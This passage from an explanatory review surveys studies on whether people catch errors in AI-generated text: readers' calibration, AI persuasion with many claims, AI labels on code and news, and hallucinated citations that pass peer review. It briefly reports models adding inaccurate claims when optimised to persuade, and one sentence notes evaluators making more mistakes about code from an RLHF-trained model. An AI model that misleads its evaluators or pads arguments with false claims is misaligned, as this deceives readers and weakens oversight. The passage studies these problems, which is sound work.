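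They also measured discrimination, which is whether people were more confident about right answers than wrong ones. Their measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' usual explanations:

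| Model and type of question | AUC of the model's probabilities | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, the models' figures correspond to a d′ of about 1 and the readers' to about 0.3. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful evidence about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

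Readers were also too confident overall on the multiple-choice questions, and their calibration error was much larger than the models'. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about. GPT-3.5 got only 55 per cent of its set right, so a reader who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions is a weaker explanation for readers' poor discrimination between right and wrong answers, which depends on how they ranked the answers and not on how high their estimates were.

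In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that began by stating that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Some explanations were long, with a median of between 64 and 115 words depending on the model, others were short, and some contained only the answer and the statement of confidence. Readers' estimates rose steadily with the confidence of the wording. Longer explanations also made readers more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation).

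People do understand "I am not sure", and a model that used the phrase at the right times could help them. To test this, the researchers looked only at ratings from the second experiment where the model's wording matched its hidden probability. In those cases, readers' confidence was better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They could tell more often that the model might be wrong, but they didn't know enough to correct it.

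### Arguments full of factual claims

Longer arguments usually have room for more factual claims, which seem to persuade people even when many are false. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discuss political issues with language models meant to change their minds. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the discussion. It is unclear whether they knew they were talking to an AI.

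The researchers tried eight persuasion strategies, including telling stories and appealing to the participant's moral values. The most effective strategy, giving plenty of facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

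Using a language model with web search, they then checked 466,769 of the claims. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81 per cent of the claims as more accurate than not, but the most persuasive approaches were often less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed the instruction to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, against 78 per cent with other instructions. The researchers estimated what would happen if a developer chose the model, instructions and training for persuasiveness alone:

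| | Average setting | Most persuasive settings |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Factual claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

A participant would therefore meet between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation in the most persuasive settings, compared with about one on average. But falsehoods do not seem to be more persuasive than facts. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. They also found no evidence that inaccurate claims added persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims. The more likely explanation is that a model producing a lot of evidence runs out of good evidence, and readers don't find it less persuasive when it adds inaccurate claims.

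Most of these results come from conversations, where the model can reply to objections, which it can't do in a report or article. But some participants in the same project read a fixed message of about 200 words. Judging from the published comparisons, these messages moved opinions by about 7 points, about two-thirds as much as a conversation did.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, went on to compare more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with skilled people. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and had researched the issues in advance. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The systems also beat professional canvassers at changing opinions and persuading people to give real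 money to charity.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. It then did no better than the debaters, who had by then received extra coaching. Because the limit changed speed, length and the number of claims together, this result alone can't show which mattered. In a separate analysis, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

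The participants in this study were poor judges of whether their partner was telling the truth. Their ratings of how far it had "lied or made things up" had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of claims that were inaccurate. They also felt they had learned a lot from false claims, about as much as from true ones. Here too, it is unclear whether participants knew when they were facing an AI, although an essay-length reply within a second was a strong hint.

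When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect of a conversation with the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect any effect of the conversations with people.

### Whether machine errors are harder to catch than human ones

None of these experiments tested whether readers miss machine errors more often than equally serious human ones. Steyvers and colleagues used no human-written answers, and Schlippe and colleagues used no human-written false stories. People wrote only about 2 per cent of the news fragments in *Can Humans Tell?*. Shekar and colleagues didn't sort the doctors' answers by accuracy before showing them to readers, and Schneiders and colleagues didn't check the accuracy of any of the legal advice. The 2026 persuasion study checked claims by both people and machines, but it measured changes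 of opinion and a general sense of having been lied to, not whether participants noticed particular errors. Other researchers may have made the comparison.

In the medical study, six physicians who didn't know the sources found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-3's 150 answers and the doctors'. Lay readers called 81 per cent of the doctors' answers valid, and would have called about 91 per cent of GPT-3's valid if they had seen its high- and low-accuracy answers in the proportions of the full set. So they may have been readier to accept GPT-3's answers than doctors' answers of similar quality. That would make them miss more of GPT-3's errors but also wrongly reject fewer of its good answers. It doesn't follow that they were worse at telling its good answers from its bad ones.

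A fair test would show readers sound and flawed texts by both people and models, without giving them any reason to think about machines. Researchers would also have to match the errors. They could put the same mistake, such as the self-selection in the wellness report, into both kinds of text, so that any difference in d′ would come from the surrounding writing. But this would leave out any differences between the mistakes models make and those people make. To include these, researchers could collect errors that people and models had made on their own and ask experts to rate how serious each one was. The experts would then have to decide, for example, whether an invented reference is as bad as a faulty inference.

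## What changes when readers are told that a machine wrote the text

Researchers can give all readers the same flawed text and tell only some of them that a machine wrote it, which avoids the difficulty of matching machine errors with equally serious human ones. The most direct test so far used computer code.

### Programmers who knew that Copilot wrote the code

In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 28 people, mostly students, to check and repair three small programs: a path-finding puzzle, a calculator and a zoo management system. Parts of each program were written by GitHub Copilot, a tool that generates code with a language model. The researchers deliberately chose requests that led it to make mistakes, and the code contained 12 bugs. In the zoo program, for example, the code for lions set the colour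 of their feathers instead of their fur.

The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the participants that Copilot had written the code and told the other half nothing about its source. Everyone had 20 minutes per program and could use Copilot to help with the repairs.

The informed group fixed 57.7 per cent of the bugs (97 repairs) and the uninformed group 44.6 per cent (75 repairs), with 14 people in each group. The informed group did better on eight of the bugs, worse on one and equally well on three. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.042). If the information had no effect, a gap this large would turn up about 4 per cent of the time.

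Eleven of the 14 people in the uninformed group said afterwards that they had not realised a language model wrote the code, even though the session began with a short lesson on Copilot.

The information also changed how people worked:

| Average per program | Informed | Uninformed | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with the eyes fixed on one spot | 254 seconds | 207 seconds | 0.050 |
| Self-rated effort | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.042 |
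| Uses of tools that trace code through the program | 4.6 | 2.8 | 0.078 |
| Uses of Copilot | 11.2 | 6.1 | 0.093 |

So the informed group seems to have searched harder and found the work more tiring. The last two differences are weak evidence, because Tang and colleagues compared many kinds of behaviour and a few would probably reach that level by chance. They also conclude that informed participants paid more attention to the comments, which contained the requests that Copilot had answered, but the ratio they report, as labelled, suggests the opposite.

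Participants' remarks suggest why knowing the source might help. People usually assume that odd code has a purpose. In the path-finding program, Copilot had copied the answer to the sample problem into the code. One participant saw the numbers 1, 2 and 3 and "thought there would be some special meanings". Someone who knows that a model wrote the code has less reason to search for a hidden purpose. Some participants also expected Copilot to get details right and logic wrong, so if they had known the source, they would have known to check the logic.

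The informed group used Copilot nearly twice as often, and Copilot's suggestions may have produced some of the extra repairs. The result comes from only 28 people, few of them professionals. Both groups also knew their job was to find and repair faults, so they had more warning than most readers get.

### More doubt or better judgement

All the code that Tang's participants had to check contained bugs, so the experiment can't show whether the informed group would also have rejected or rewritten more code that was already correct.

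To see why this matters, imagine a manager who has to sort 200 reports, half of them flawed. Not knowing who wrote them, the manager rejects 50 of the flawed reports and 20 of the sound ones. A colleague then reveals that a language model wrote them all, and the manager reads them again. The table shows two ways in which this might turn out:

| | Flawed reports rejected | Sound reports rejected | Correct decisions | d′ |
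|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source unknown | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 130 of 200 | 0.84 |
| Source known, more doubt | 70 of 100 | 38 of 100 | 132 of 200 | 0.83 |
| Source known, better judgement | 70 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 150 of 200 | 1.37 |

The manager catches 20 more flawed reports in both the second and third rows. In the second row, the manager also rejects 18 more sound ones, and d′ doesn't change. A manager desperate to avoid flawed reports might accept that trade, but could have made it at any time by being stricter, without learning anything about the source. The information makes the manager better at telling sound reports from flawed ones only in the third row.

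An experiment that used only flawed reports could not distinguish the second row from the third. Tang's result is somewhat more informative because participants had to repair the bugs, which meant finding and understanding each fault. Suspicion alone would not tell them that a lion needs fur. The result is therefore some evidence of better judgement, but how much extra time participants spent and how often they changed sound code unnecessarily are unknown.

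### Longer looks at labelled code

Professional programmers also spend longer on code when they think a machine wrote it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, which came from public projects and predated October 2021. The researchers planted faults in it and put an AI label on seven passages for some participants but not others. The label named a fictional tool, CodeForgeAI, and included the request supposedly typed into it.

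The code was the same in both conditions, so the style of machine-written code can't explain differences in how people read it. Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, especially complex ones. A six-line passage that normally took about 15 seconds took about 5 seconds more with a label. A 25-line passage took about 15 seconds more, an increase of 60 per cent. The label made no meaningful difference to how long participants looked at very short, simple passages.

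The researchers also measured how far people's eyes jumped from one point to the next. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading, while long ones suggest skimming. The label did not change the length of the jumps, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time without being more thorough. But rereading the same lines is arguably more thorough, and it doesn't necessarily shorten the jumps.

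Whether the extra time helped is unknown, because the researchers decided not to score how many of the planted faults people found. They mention earlier work in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs, but the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after RLHF and still made more mistakes about them. Fourteen of Khojah's participants also used the request in the label to understand or check the code, so some of the extra time may have come from having the request rather than from learning that a machine wrote the code.

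In interviews, 20 of the 32 participants said that they had judged labelled and unlabelled code in the same way. The other 12 had changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI more expected its code to be logically sound and focused on style and consistency, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. A label may therefore draw some reviewers' attention away from the most serious errors.

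One game developer's comment echoes the confusion over the copied answer in Tang's experiment. If a person had written strangely complex code, the developer said, "there's probably a reason behind it". The same complexity in an AI-written function would just look strange.

### Writers who edited a machine's draft

How people edit a text can also show whether they treat it more critically once they know its source. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026), 297 people with a background in computing each edited three research paper abstracts. Some received the original authors' abstracts, and others received ones that GPT-4o had written from extracts of the same papers. The researchers told half of each group which kind they had.

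The editors had an incentive to take care because they could earn a $15 bonus if at least two of three reviewers accepted a randomly chosen abstract they had edited. The reviewers compared each edited abstract with the paper's original one and judged whether it adequately represented the research. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written the draft.

| Draft | Did the editor know the source? | Average size of edits, in characters | Accepted after editing |
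|---|---|---|---|
| Human | No | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human | Yes | 248 | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o | No | 245 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 211 | 77.3% |

Editors who didn't know the source changed human drafts more than machine drafts, except for those with doctorates, who changed the machine drafts more. On average, the editors rated the machine drafts 73 out of 100 for readability, compared with 68 for the human drafts.

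People changed slightly less of GPT-4o's text when they knew a machine had written it, though the difference may be due to chance (p = 0.176). This gives no evidence that knowing the source made them more critical of machine writing. The effect was clearer for human drafts, which people changed less when they knew a person had written them (p = 0.045), perhaps because they were reluctant to rewrite another researcher's work.

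Reviewers accepted human and machine drafts at similar rates after editing, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was for machine drafts, whose acceptance rate rose from 70.6 to 77.3 per cent when the editor knew the source (p = 0.081). Hazra and colleagues suggest that editing effort may explain this, since abstracts with more edits were more likely to be accepted. But editors who knew the source made fewer changes to machine drafts on average, so the amount of editing can't explain the rise. They may have chosen their changes better, or the rise may be due to chance.

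The study can't show whether disclosure helps people catch errors, because the researchers planted none and much of the editing concerned style. They also didn't vary what the reviewers knew, so the acceptance rates can't be used to infer how a reviewer would react to an AI label.

### True and false headlines

The manager's two possible responses are easier to tell apart when an experiment includes both true and false texts. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two such experiments with 4,976 people in total. In the first, Americans saw 16 news stories, half true and half false, as they might appear on Facebook, with a headline and a picture. Each story had an original headline and one that ChatGPT had written from the full article, and participants saw a mixture of the two.

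An AI label lowered the perceived accuracy of the ChatGPT headlines by 0.21 points on a six-point scale, about equally for true and false stories. Without labels, people rated true headlines about 1.3 points higher than false ones, and the labels left that gap about the same. Readers became more sceptical of the headlines overall but little or no better at telling true ones from false ones. Ratings of human-written headlines fell by a similar amount when the researchers wrongly labelled them as AI-generated.

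Labelling headlines as AI-generated added only a little doubt, about a third as much as labelling false headlines as false. Without the label, people rated ChatGPT headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the human originals, and the label did little more than cancel that difference.

The second experiment, in the United States and Britain, told some participants what the label "AI-generated" meant. The label had no significant effect when it meant that AI had improved a journalist's prose or written a first draft from a journalist's sources. It lowered ratings when it meant that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, and lowered them about as much when participants got no definition. People therefore seem to assume that AI did all the work unless they are told otherwise.

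Headlines are a poor test of whether a label encourages better reasoning, because they contain no argument to examine. Even if the label makes readers more careful, they can do little except rely on what they already know.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, calculated d′ directly, but for social-media posts with images. They showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union true and false claims, some with photographs and some with AI-generated pictures. Average d′ was 0.47 for people who saw no labels and 0.41 for those who did, so labels made people slightly worse at separating true claims from false ones (p = 0.046).

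Participants seem to have treated the label as a sign that the claim was false. They correctly judged false claims with AI pictures 84.9 per cent of the time when the pictures were labelled and 82.1 per cent when they weren't. But labels also made them less willing to believe true claims with AI pictures and more willing to believe false claims with ordinary photographs. Altay and Gilardi looked for a similar effect on unlabelled headlines and found none.

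In both studies the researchers made AI items as likely to be true as false, so the label carried no information about truth, and using it as a clue could only waste effort or cause mistakes. This design may be unfair to the participants. Höltervennhoff and colleagues took their posts from fact-checking sites and could not find enough true claims with AI pictures, so they had to rewrite the captions of false ones. Fact-checkers mostly cover falsehoods, so this doesn't establish how often such posts are false in general. But on a website where most AI pictures accompanied false claims, distrusting labelled posts would improve people's judgements without making them better at examining claims.

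### Labels on articles and arguments

Longer texts give readers more to examine, but most experiments with them have not varied whether the text was correct. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) has the best sample, with 3,861 British adults surveyed in mid-2024. They came from a panel recruited from randomly chosen addresses, so the results should represent the public better than those from volunteers on survey websites.

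Participants read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of circumstances, on a page that looked like the BBC's website. About half of them saw a notice at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated the report. The notice lowered readers' ratings of the article's accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. It also slightly reduced interest in the policy, but had no detectable effect on support for it or on concern about online misinformation.

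Before reading the article, some participants also saw a short explanation of generative AI and its use in journalism. The explanation made the label less damaging, although Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite. Based on the figures, the label appears to have lowered the article's score by about a quarter of a point among people who had not read the explanation and by less than a tenth of a point among those who had. At the time, 53 per cent of the people they asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, or weren't sure. The label's effect may be smaller now that AI is more familiar.

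This experiment can't show whether the label improved readers' judgement or just made them more doubtful, because everyone read about the same policy and nobody saw a version with planted errors. Some people read a one-sided article that promised an end to choosing between heating and eating, while others read a balanced one that also covered the costs. If the label had made people examine arguments more closely, it might have lowered the perceived accuracy of the one-sided article more. It lowered both by about the same amount, which is a hint that readers just became more doubtful, but a weak one, because a one-sided article isn't necessarily inaccurate.

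Even when a label lowers trust, it may not stop a text from changing people's minds. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o that argued for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. One group was told that an expert AI model had written the message, another was told that a human policy expert had, and the third saw no label.

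The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label changed that by 0.11 points compared with no label (95 per cent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so any loss of persuasive power was probably less than a fifth of the total effect. The label also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was. Of those who saw the label, 94.6 per cent believed that an AI was the author, so the results can't be explained by people overlooking it.

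This seems to conflict with the British result on perceived accuracy. The wording of the labels may partly explain the difference, because "expert AI model" sounds more reassuring than "ChatGPT". In both studies, a label hardly changed support for a policy.

Gallegos and colleagues corrected any factual errors in the messages before using them. If the arguments were good, readers had no reason to resist them just because a machine wrote them. The experiment therefore shows that a label didn't make people doubt accurate messages, but it didn't test whether a label would have helped them resist misleading ones.

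Results from other studies of persuasion are mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one experiment in which people judged arguments with an AI label less persuasive than identical ones with a human label, particularly when the supposed human was an expert. In another, disclosure made little difference to how persuasive messages were when they were tailored to the reader's personality. Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure persuasion, since a reader can call an argument weak and still move towards its conclusion.

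*Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) showed that source labels can strongly affect how people judge an argument's quality. Participants read pairs of persuasive paragraphs on the same topic, one by a person and one by a model, and chose which supported the argument better. They chose the human paragraph 48.9 per cent of the time without labels, 63.7 per cent with correct labels, and 31.6 per cent when the researchers secretly swapped the labels.

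The paragraphs stayed the same, so the labels must have caused these shifts. If readers had responded to the labels by studying the arguments more carefully, they should have reached similar conclusions when the labels were swapped. Instead, many preferred whichever paragraph was labeled as human-written. The study doesn't provide a d′ for error detection because the researchers never established which paragraph in each pair was better.

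Some readers also regain their trust for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Altay and Gilardi describe an experiment by Toff and Simon in which an AI label made news articles seem less trustworthy, but the effect was much smaller when readers could see a list of the sources the AI had used. A list of made-up citations might reassure readers just as much if they didn't look any of them up.

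### What readers assume without a label

All these comparisons depend on what people believe when nobody tells them the source. If most already suspected a machine, a label would add little. One researcher describes two experiments on this with more than 1,300 Americans in The Conversation, a website where academics write about their research. Participants read AI-generated personal messages, such as an apology by email, and gave their impressions of the sender. Some knew an AI had written the message, some believed a person had, some heard it could be either, and some had no information about the source.

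Readers who knew that AI had written a message thought the sender lazy and insincere, while those who believed a person had written the same words thought the sender genuine and thoughtful. Readers who were told nothing about who wrote it judged the sender as favourably as those who believed a person had. Even people who often used AI were no more suspicious when nobody mentioned it.

These readers were judging a sender's character, not looking for mistakes, and whether an apology is sincere depends on who wrote it, unlike whether an argument is sound. The result still suggests that readers normally treat undisclosed AI text as if a person wrote it, though they may not believe this firmly. When Gallegos and colleagues asked people who had seen no label who the author was, 39 per cent said a person, 31 per cent said an AI and the rest were unsure. The question may have prompted them to consider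 an AI author.

A general warning that a machine might have written the text doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) cites an experiment by Köbis and Mossink in which such warnings lowered trust in the texts but did not significantly improve people's ability to tell which ones were machine-written. Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe two studies of deepfakes (realistic fake videos) in which warnings made viewers more sceptical of both real and fake videos.

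### The missing experiment

No experiment seems to have given readers flawed and sound versions of the same prose argument and told only some readers that a machine wrote it. Researchers also don't know whether people who are good at recognising AI text are less vulnerable to the falsehoods in it, according to *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter*.

The closest work concerns factual accuracy. Besides the headline experiments, Höltervennhoff and colleagues mention a study by Li and Yang that put AI labels on accurate and inaccurate articles. The labels had no significant effect on how accurate or credible readers found the articles.

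An AI label may not affect readers of arguments the way it affects readers of headlines or code. A programmer can run a program or trace its logic, so extra effort has a good chance of exposing a bug, while someone reading a headline has nothing to work through. In the invented wellness report, a label might prompt a reader to notice the self-selection, but it would help with the 11.3 per cent figure only if the reader then looked for a source.

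An experiment to test this would not need to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in d′ from 0.84 to 1.37, researchers would need roughly 210 judgements of flawed texts and 210 of sound ones in each group. Forty-two readers per group could supply these by judging ten texts each, but researchers would want more readers because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. If knowing the source raised d′ by only 0.2, they would need about seven times as many judgements.

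## What gets past peer reviewers

Journals and conferences usually ask two or three specialists to look for faults in a paper before accepting it. These peer reviewers know the subject and have agreed to be critical, so they should catch more than the lay readers in most of the experiments so far. They still miss many faults, and medical journal editors knew this decades before language models could write papers.

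### Errors that researchers planted

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, had already accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. They reported the results in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*. The 221 reviewers who replied commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed that number significantly. One group thought the paper was an ordinary submission, and its results were not significantly different either.

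Ten years later, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) published a larger trial, *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* They sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some of them after the first paper helped little. They most often caught a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, a problem similar to the self-selection in the invented wellness report. More than 60 per cent of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of the others.

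Journal editors hope that one reviewer will catch what another misses. If three reviewers each have an independent 29 per cent chance of finding a given major error, all three will miss it about 36 per cent of the time (0.71³). Real reviewers tend to overlook the same things, so the true figure is probably higher.

The reviewers may have noticed slightly more flaws than these counts show, since someone who has found enough to reject a paper has little reason to list everything else. Neither trial included an undamaged version of the papers, so we can't calculate a false alarm rate or d′. People wrote all of these papers, so a reviewer who overlooks a bad inference in a machine-written paper today is not necessarily doing worse than reviewers did in 1998.

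### References to works that don't exist

Experiments with planted errors can't measure how many flawed papers journals publish, and specialists may disagree about whether an argument in a real paper is sound. References are easier to judge because the cited work normally either exists or doesn't. Hallucinated citations are therefore the clearest measure of what reviewers let through, although they are only one kind of error and often not the most serious.

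Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from the preprint collections arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles that consists mostly of peer-reviewed work. The method had four steps:

1. The researchers searched for each cited title in two large catalogues of scholarly work, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found 95.1 per cent of them.
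2. A small OpenAI model removed references to non-academic sources, such as websites, and repaired titles that the software had misread. That left 1.54 per cent without a match.
3. They looked up the rest on Google Scholar. They accepted a reference if they found a matching record, or if several papers had cited a work with the same title.
4. They compared the share still unmatched with the share before ChatGPT, when unmatched references came mainly from formatting problems and obscure sources. They attributed only the increase to language models.

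In essence, the estimate for a month is

invented references ≈ N × (u − u₀)

where N is the number of references in that month's papers, u the share without a match and u₀ the share without a match before ChatGPT. This gives a total without establishing that any particular reference is fake. For August 2025, the last month of data, the results were:

| Collection | Invented references, as a share of all references | Estimated number that month |
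|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate that papers from 2025 in these four collections contain 146,932 hallucinated citations. The figure is less exact than it looks, because the last four months are a projection and nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers checked a 10 per cent sample and apparently scaled it up. The method would also miss any invented work that several papers cite. But new papers cite very recent work that the catalogues may not have listed yet, which could inflate the estimate.

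The invented references are spread across many papers, with only a few in most of them. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. The problem was worst in the social sciences and computer science, and in subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing. Papers by one author or a small team had more invented references than papers by large teams.

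The affected papers also tended to have less experienced senior authors. Before 2023, these researchers had published 62 per cent fewer papers than authors with comparable papers on arXiv, and 27 per cent fewer than those with comparable papers in PubMed Central. An experienced researcher is more likely to notice an unfamiliar title in a reference list on their own subject.

### How many survive moderation and review

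arXiv does not send papers to reviewers, but moderators turn some away. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 rejected manuscripts and found that their rate of invented references was 4.5 times that of accepted ones. Even so, an estimated 78.8 per cent of the invented references passed moderation, because most were in papers that looked acceptable.

To see what journals catch, the researchers traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central. They estimate that 85.3 per cent of the invented references remained in the published versions. Rates were markedly lower in the top tenth of journals by scientific impact and markedly higher in the bottom tenth, with no clear trend in between.

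The 85.3 per cent figure covers only preprints that a journal went on to publish. If a reviewer spotted a fake reference and the journal rejected the paper, that paper would not be in the sample unless another journal published it. The company Grounded AI told Naddaf and Quill (2026), for their *Nature* feature *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, that its checking tool flags about ten times as many potential problems in submitted manuscripts as in published ones. Grounded AI sells the tool, and journals reject bad papers for many other reasons, but the difference suggests that peer review and editorial checks filter out more than Zhao's figure implies. They do this mostly by rejecting whole papers, and journals seldom correct the references in papers they accept.

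### The *Lancet* audit

Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, examined nearly 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. (Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* prints 4,406, apparently with two digits swapped.) The audit has two measures, which are easy to confuse. A paper with three invented references counts once in the middle column below and three times in the last. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, gives both sets of figures:

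| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | about 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (last quarter only) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

One paper in 277 is about 36 in 10,000, so the share of affected papers rose about tenfold. The number of fabricated references per paper rose more than twelvefold.

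The two large audits give very different estimates of how many invented references the same archive contains. Papers in Zhao's PubMed Central sample had about 51 references each, so an excess of 0.27 per cent amounts to nearly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers. That is about 27 times what Topaz and colleagues found for the end of 2025. One reason is that Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed identifier, about 97 million of more than 125 million. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so their check would include it only if a person or software had attached another paper's identifier to it. They also judged references individually, whereas Zhao and colleagues counted every unexplained mismatch, which may include real works with garbled titles. The true number probably lies between the two. Both audits found a steep rise from mid-2024, which is better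 established than either total.

A smaller check by *Nature* and Grounded AI falls in between. Software screened more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers, and journalists examined the 100 most suspicious by hand. In 65 of them, at least one reference seemed to point to a publication that does not exist. In 22, the flagged references were genuine, and the other 13 cases were unclear. The 65 make up about 1.6 per cent of the publications screened, compared with 0.2 per cent in the *Lancet* audit for the same year. If that rate held for all scholarly publishing, more than 110,000 publications from 2025 would be affected.

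The 22 false alarms show that checking software makes mistakes. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects its first version, which had reported that 17 per cent of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced. Software that reads references from a PDF can drop a space and break a genuine identifier, or mistake part of a table for a reference, and either error looks just like a fake citation.

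### A leading AI conference

At least three reviewers read each submission to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. GPTZero checked 4,841 of the papers accepted for 2025 and confirmed at least 100 hallucinated citations in 51 of them, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, reports at least 53 affected papers. Either figure is about 1.1 per cent of the papers checked. One paper cited a work by "John Doe and Jane Smith", and another contained 15 invented references.

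GPTZero sells AI detectors and was using the analysis to promote a new citation checker, so it had an interest in finding a lot of fakes. But its count looks low beside later figures. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) found that about one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025 had at least two references that were probably hallucinated, and that the rate was similar at USENIX Security, a computer-security conference. Some of the flagged papers had won awards. The study's definition includes real titles with substantially wrong authors, and it describes the references only as "likely" hallucinated, whereas a GPTZero employee checked each of the company's cases by hand.

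### Why reviewers miss them

Invented references are usually made of plausible parts. Naddaf and Quill analyse an example from a test of GPT-4o, a supposed 2022 article on single-session treatments for mental health. The listed first author has published on such treatments, and the listed co-authors have written papers with that person. The journal exists, the volume and page numbers fit the year, and the identifier begins like others from the same journal. A reviewer who knows the field recognises the names and doesn't check the reference.

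When Zhao and colleagues could match the names on an invented reference to real people, those people had published 69 per cent more than the people named on comparable genuine references. Familiar names may reassure the specialists who are best placed to notice that a cited paper is not in the literature they know.

The *GhostCite* survey found that most reviewers don't check references thoroughly. Asking them to look for fakes may not be enough to change this. The NeurIPS board told Goldman that it had asked reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations, but the papers in GPTZero's count still got through. Those reviewers had a general warning about AI errors, but it is unknown how many knew that a particular author had used a language model.

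Spot checks are not much help either, because most affected papers contain only one or two fakes. Suppose a paper has 50 references, of which two are invented, and a reviewer opens five at random. The chance of missing both is

(45 × 44) / (50 × 49) ≈ 0.81

If three reviewers each checked references this way independently, all three would miss both fakes about 53 per cent of the time. A reviewer who does pick an invented reference may still find it on Google Scholar, which lists some works only because other papers have cited them. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries that match no real publication.

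Reviewers don't have time to check everything. NeurIPS received 12,343 valid submissions in 2023 and 21,575 in 2025. The submissions to ICLR 2026 contained more than 700,000 references, according to Naddaf and Quill. Spending one minute looking up each reference would take more than 11,600 hours in total. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* adds that reference lists have grown much longer over the years, so manual checks are unrealistic for co-authors too.

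### Authors who missed their own

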